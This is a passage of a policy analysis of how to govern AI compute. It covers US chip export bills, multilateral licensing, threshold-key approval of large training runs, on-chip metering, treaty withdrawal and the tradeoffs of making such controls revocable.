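| MATCH Act | Pushes allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | Cleared for the defence act |
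| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department more authority over rented chips | Passed the House in January, not the Senate by mid-November |

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) began as a milder measure. Its original text required the Commerce Department to show two committees each licence application for China, including the number of chips and the buyer, at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could then block the licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has a similar power over arms sales but has never used it to block one. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The notice requirement was therefore the bill's more useful provision, because the committees would have seen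 the approvals for 879,000 chips before they took effect.

The later version goes further. Eastland says it would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban as permanent. After an 18-month ban, the decision may return to the Commerce Department, whereas a permanent ban would last until Congress repealed it. Either way, no president could lawfully trade Blackwell sales for magnets while the ban was in force.

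A statute still depends on the executive branch to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept renewing that instruction throughout the year. If a president likewise declined to enforce a chip law, Congress could hold hearings but could not prosecute exporters. Some exporters might comply anyway, in case a later administration did prosecute.

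The Chip Security Act also includes a formal way out of its verification requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which contains the bill's text as of June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a means of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Location software, regular inspections or stocktaking would qualify. The department could waive the requirement if it found, among other things, that it unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, but would not need a vote. The text also excludes chips inside the United States, so it would not help reveal whether the United States had exempted itself from a shared limit on training.

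The Remote Access Security Act would mainly expand the executive's powers. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, it would give the Commerce Department greater authority to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. That would help address the legal doubts about the November rule, but the next administration could still drop a control that the law permits but doesn't require.

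### Licensing by several supplier states

The MATCH Act would pressure other suppliers to bring their rules closer to American ones. It would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). According to Eastland, American officials would negotiate with the allies for a period and then apply American controls to foreign companies. ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

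This may tighten the controls while Washington supports them, but it does little to preserve them afterwards, because allies that restricted sales under pressure have less reason to continue once the pressure stops. In the earlier calculation with several suppliers, putting them all under one government raised the chance that denial would fail from 2% to 20%.

Joint licensing would instead give each supplier state a say in the others' exports. No group does this for AI chips, but the Western allies did it for other goods during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan belonged to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members were not supposed to sell the most restricted goods to communist countries unless every member agreed. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the rules on its own companies.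 In the early 1980s, without the required approval, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union equipment for making submarine propellers.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia, agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. The United States could therefore approve H200s for China without asking the Netherlands or Japan. Under CoCom's rule, it would have needed their consent to relax the policy and to accept trade concessions in return.

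Joint licensing does not stop the United States from exempting itself, because an export committee has no authority over what it does with chips at home. Washington would also have to give up freedom it now has, which it might do to get fuller cooperation. According to Eastland, ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government is being asked to accept a considerable loss and could reasonably demand a vote in exchange. The MATCH Act's threat of American controls makes it harder for the Dutch to insist on one.

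### Shared keys for large training runs

Multiparty control could also cover domestic use. Several parties, possibly including rival states, companies and an international body, would have to approve any training run above an agreed size before a data centre could begin it. This remains a proposal, and Sastry and colleagues counted it among the hardware methods they called highly speculative.

The cryptography is old. In 1979 Adi Shamir described how to divide a secret so that any three of five people can recover it. The secret is a number s, and someone picks random numbers a and b to define the curve

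y = s + ax + bx²

Each person receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore the secret s, but two reveal nothing about s because they are compatible with every possible value. Later methods let the holders sign an order together without assembling the secret in one place. A chip could check the signature before starting work.

A version of shared control already protects the top level of the internet's address system. ICANN, the organisation in charge, keeps the main cryptographic key at two sites. It appoints seven officers for each site, and staff can use the key there only when at least three of them are present. The officers come from many countries, although both sites are in the United States.

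Suppose five parties hold keys to a data centre, any three can authorise a run, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. The run goes ahead if three, four or all five make that mistake:

chance of wrongful approval = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three parties out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The result is about 6%, compared with 20% if one party holds the only key. The table also shows how often the group would block a safe run if each party had a 20% chance of wrongly refusing it.

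| Approvals required | Dangerous run goes ahead | Safe run is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring approval from three of five parties makes both wrongful approval and the blocking of useful work less likely than giving one party the only key. Requiring all five almost eliminates wrongful approval but lets any one party block useful work or demand something for its consent. Under the three-of-five rule, a party that makes such a demand gains little, because the developer can ask the other four.

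These figures depend heavily on the keyholders deciding independently. If one state in effect controls two of the keys, the chance of wrongful approval rises to 10%, and if it controls three, the chance goes back to 20%. The risk also grows with repeated applications. If the parties judged each of ten dangerous runs afresh, the chance of approving at least one would be 45%, compared with 89% for a single key.

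Shared keys cannot restrain a state that both hosts the chips and controls the company that designs them. A chip needs approval only if its designer built in that requirement, and the host can order chips without it for its own use. It can also disconnect chips that the other parties have authorised. The host can then carry out a dangerous run whenever it wants, so the chance returns to 20% however many keys the others hold. This describes the United States fairly well, because most of the world's AI chips are on its territory and American companies design nearly all of them. Shared keys would work better for a data centre in a country that designs no chips, since the host would depend on others for replacements.

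### Hardware that reports or limits a chip's use

Any scheme of this kind needs hardware that can detect a large run. Several research groups have proposed on-chip metering, in which a chip counts the operations it performs. Ansari compares three designs.

One design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. A second design puts one "guarantee processor" in a protected enclosure between the AI chip and the rest of the machine, where it can track every instruction and data transfer. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. The cheapest option adapts the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari considers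 these counters suitable for domestic regulation with cooperative cloud companies but not for hostile owners, because engineers designed them for finding faults.

For agreements between states, Ansari proposes that AI chips be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency already applies this standard to nuclear equipment. Its seals let inspectors tell afterwards that someone opened a container, but they do not stop a government from opening it. Ansari's reason is that it is unrealistic to expect hardware to resist a determined state indefinitely.

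Tamper evidence is useful only if someone can act on it. Exporters can refuse further chips to an importer that breaks the rules. If the main exporter breaks them, the others learn of it sooner but may have nothing to withhold that would hurt it quickly. They would still gain some time to prepare, and a government that expects to be caught may hesitate to defect.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. On the estimates he cites, on-chip metering would be in widespread use between late 2031 and 2034 if chip companies had begun developing it in April 2026, when his paper appeared. He warns that chip manufacturing may by then be too dispersed for a few companies to put metering into most new chips.

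The growth of the chip stock helps a little. If it doubles every nine months and every new chip has a meter, chips without meters fall to about 6% of the total in three years, but there would still be enough of them for large training runs.

Outsiders can monitor some signs of computing without the holder's permission. Infrared images taken from above show the heat from a large data centre, and electricity use roughly indicates how much computing takes place inside. Ansari points out that neither can distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study reports how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

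Location tracking is further along. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for American government audits, according to Eastland. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia imposed the requirement itself and could presumably withdraw it. The reports are also meant for the American government, so they would not help a foreign ministry that suspected Washington had stopped enforcing its own rules.

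Hardware that can limit a chip's use gives its controller more power to misuse than hardware that only reports on the chip. A state that could remotely disable a customer's chips would have leverage immediately, without waiting for the customer to need new ones. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that confines a chip to one area. Reporting can also be misused, though less seriously, because it strengthens what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

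What a chip does when its licence lapses also matters. If the chip keeps running, a holder can end a limit by letting the licence lapse. If it stops, the limit remains in force, but the licensing authority can cut off every user by not renewing licences. Letting any three of five parties renew licences reduces that risk but does not remove it.

### Agreements to halt or cap training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines most of these ideas in a "Compute Pause Button", an international system for stopping training runs above a set amount of compute. The system would use hardware limits, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls on exports and production. The paper says it is liable to collapse if any of the three is missing, and a dominant exporter could remove the legal controls by changing its own policy. The paper acknowledges that the political will and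 some of the technology don't exist yet. Ansari found in April 2026 that international proposals in general were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

A compute cap also has to fall as training methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that a panel of experts lower the cap when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than before. A powerful member could press the panel not to lower it, which would weaken the agreement without anyone formally withdrawing.

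Existing arms treaties suggest what withdrawal might look like. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the paper's models, lets a member leave after 90 days' notice, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires about the same. The United States has left three arms control treaties since 2000, each after six months' notice: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

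These periods are short for AI. A run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 94 million H100-hours, so a state with a million H100s ready could finish one about four days after its obligations ended. Its partners would have had only three or six months to prepare.

Longer notice of withdrawal would help if the leaving state respected it. An agreement could also attach consequences to withdrawal. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to take back equipment from a buyer that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to imported chips, but this would not restrain the main exporter, which has nothing to return.

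Domestic law can make leaving a treaty harder. Since December 2023, a US statute has barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty. No court has tested the NATO provision, and a president can greatly weaken an alliance or a treaty without formally leaving it.

### Public compute shared by middle powers

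Countries that make few or no advanced chips can reduce their dependence by owning computers together. Europe already does this through EuroHPC, a body that the European Union and participating countries fund jointly. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors of roughly the H100's speed. Together they provide about 1.4% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI can use. At the same assumed efficiency, JUPITER would need more than five months to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and the scientists it normally serves could not use it during that time. In 2025 the European Commission proposed sites with around 100,000 AI chips each. One such site could complete the same run in about 39 days.

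Shared machines protect their members' access to compute. If an American cloud company closed its European accounts, a shared machine such as JUPITER would keep running, and European governments could better resist demands attached to cloud services. But this protection weakens over time, because the chips come from Nvidia, and a pool that receives no new ones loses half its share of world compute in about nine months. The members also have to trust the member that houses the machine, because it could disconnect the others.

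Pooled compute does little to support a scheme for denying compute to others. It cannot stop the United States from selling to a forbidden buyer or training a model above an agreed limit, and the pool's members would need their own rules about whom to serve. Ansari also lists Haydn Belfield's proposal for an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. The partnership could spread the benefits of AI more widely, but an American withdrawal would probably end it.

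| Design | Status in December 2026 | Holder stops enforcing | Holder exempts itself | Holder uses its control for other ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Three bills close to passage | Officials can neglect the law | No protection in the current bills | Limits what a president can trade away |
| Joint licensing | None for AI chips | Others can object to a sale | No protection | Others must accept the bargain |
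| Shared keys | Proposed | Three parties must agree to relax the rule | Fails if the host designs the chips | One party cannot set a price alone |
| Reporting hardware | Location software being introduced, metering at the research stage | Works if others receive the reports | Reveals it, if the host's chips have meters | Tells the holder more about its customers |
| Treaty cap | Proposed | Others stay bound but lose supply | Detectable with good verification | Depends on the treaty's wording |
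| Pooled compute | Exists on a small scale | Protects access for a time | No protection | Weakens threats to cut off access |

### The case for keeping governance revocable

A scheme that nobody can revoke may preserve a mistake. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), written by a former congressman, gives an example from his own record. In 1998 he voted for a defence act that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which they advertised as free of those rules. Congress did not authorise the president to relax the rules until a defence act signed in January 2013, more than 14 years later.

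He thinks the new chip bills would repeat the mistake, citing Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales are weaker evidence than the satellite case, because Chinese regulators had discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 even when Washington allowed them. Some of Huawei's growth would probably have come without American restrictions.

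The history of the chip controls supports him on a narrower point. BIS discovered within a year that its 2022 limit on data exchange did not work, and replaced it without waiting for Congress. The original AI OVERWATCH Act would have written the technical limits into law. Officials could not have changed them until 18 months after submitting a national security strategy, and then only if a majority of an interagency committee agreed. This would have delayed justified corrections as well as unjustified loosening.

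A more serious objection is that strict worldwide control would concentrate political power. Nuclear inspectors can monitor fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity, but nobody has found a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses of AI chips while protecting other users' privacy. Strict control would therefore require broad surveillance of computing, and whoever ran it could decide which companies, researchers and governments may use an essential technology. Leaders who wanted to stay in power could use this control against their opponents. If AI also made their rule much harder to overthrow, the damage might be permanent, which is the kind of harm that strict control is supposed to prevent. The danger is greater when democratic institutions are already weakening.

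People who hold this view can still support some export controls and identity checks for large customers. Their objection grows with the severity of the scheme and is strongest for worldwide limits built into every chip. Anyone who proposes slowing AI therefore has to count the danger from enforcing the slowdown. Nobody has good estimates of the risks with or without such limits, so the objection does not prove that the limits would be worse than having none.

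Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against this danger. They would exclude small-scale AI and non-AI computing, protect users' privacy, and impose controls in advance only where the risks justify them. They would also regularly review which technologies the controls cover, and subject every control to substantive limits and fair procedures. Regular review requires rules that someone can change, so it conflicts with any attempt to make a scheme permanent. The guardrails restrain a holder only if a court, a legislature or another state can enforce them.

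Whether revocability is a safeguard depends on who has the power to revoke. Let q be the chance that a scheme proves mistaken or abusive, r the chance that the holder would then end it, and d the chance that the holder would end a good scheme. H is the harm from a bad scheme that continues, and B is the harm from losing a good one. The holder's power to revoke does more good than harm if

q × r × H > (1 − q) × d × B

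Suppose that q and d are both 0.2 and that r, the chance that the holder would end a bad scheme, is 0.5. The holder's power to revoke is worth having if a lasting bad scheme would do at least 1.6 times as much harm as losing a good one. But a holder that profits from the abuse is unlikely to end it. If r is only 0.05, a lasting bad scheme would have to do at least 16 times as much harm as losing a good one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a holder's freedom to leave protects others much better against its honest mistakes than against abuse it profits from.

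With an expiry date, the control lapses unless a legislature or several states renew it, so ending it doesn't depend on the holder's goodwill. Both abusive and good schemes then need fresh support every few years. If renewal requires every party's consent, any of them can end the control by refusing, while a majority rule lets it survive one defection. As with the shared keys, requiring more approvals involves a tradeoff, because it makes an abusive scheme less likely to continue but a good one more likely to lapse.
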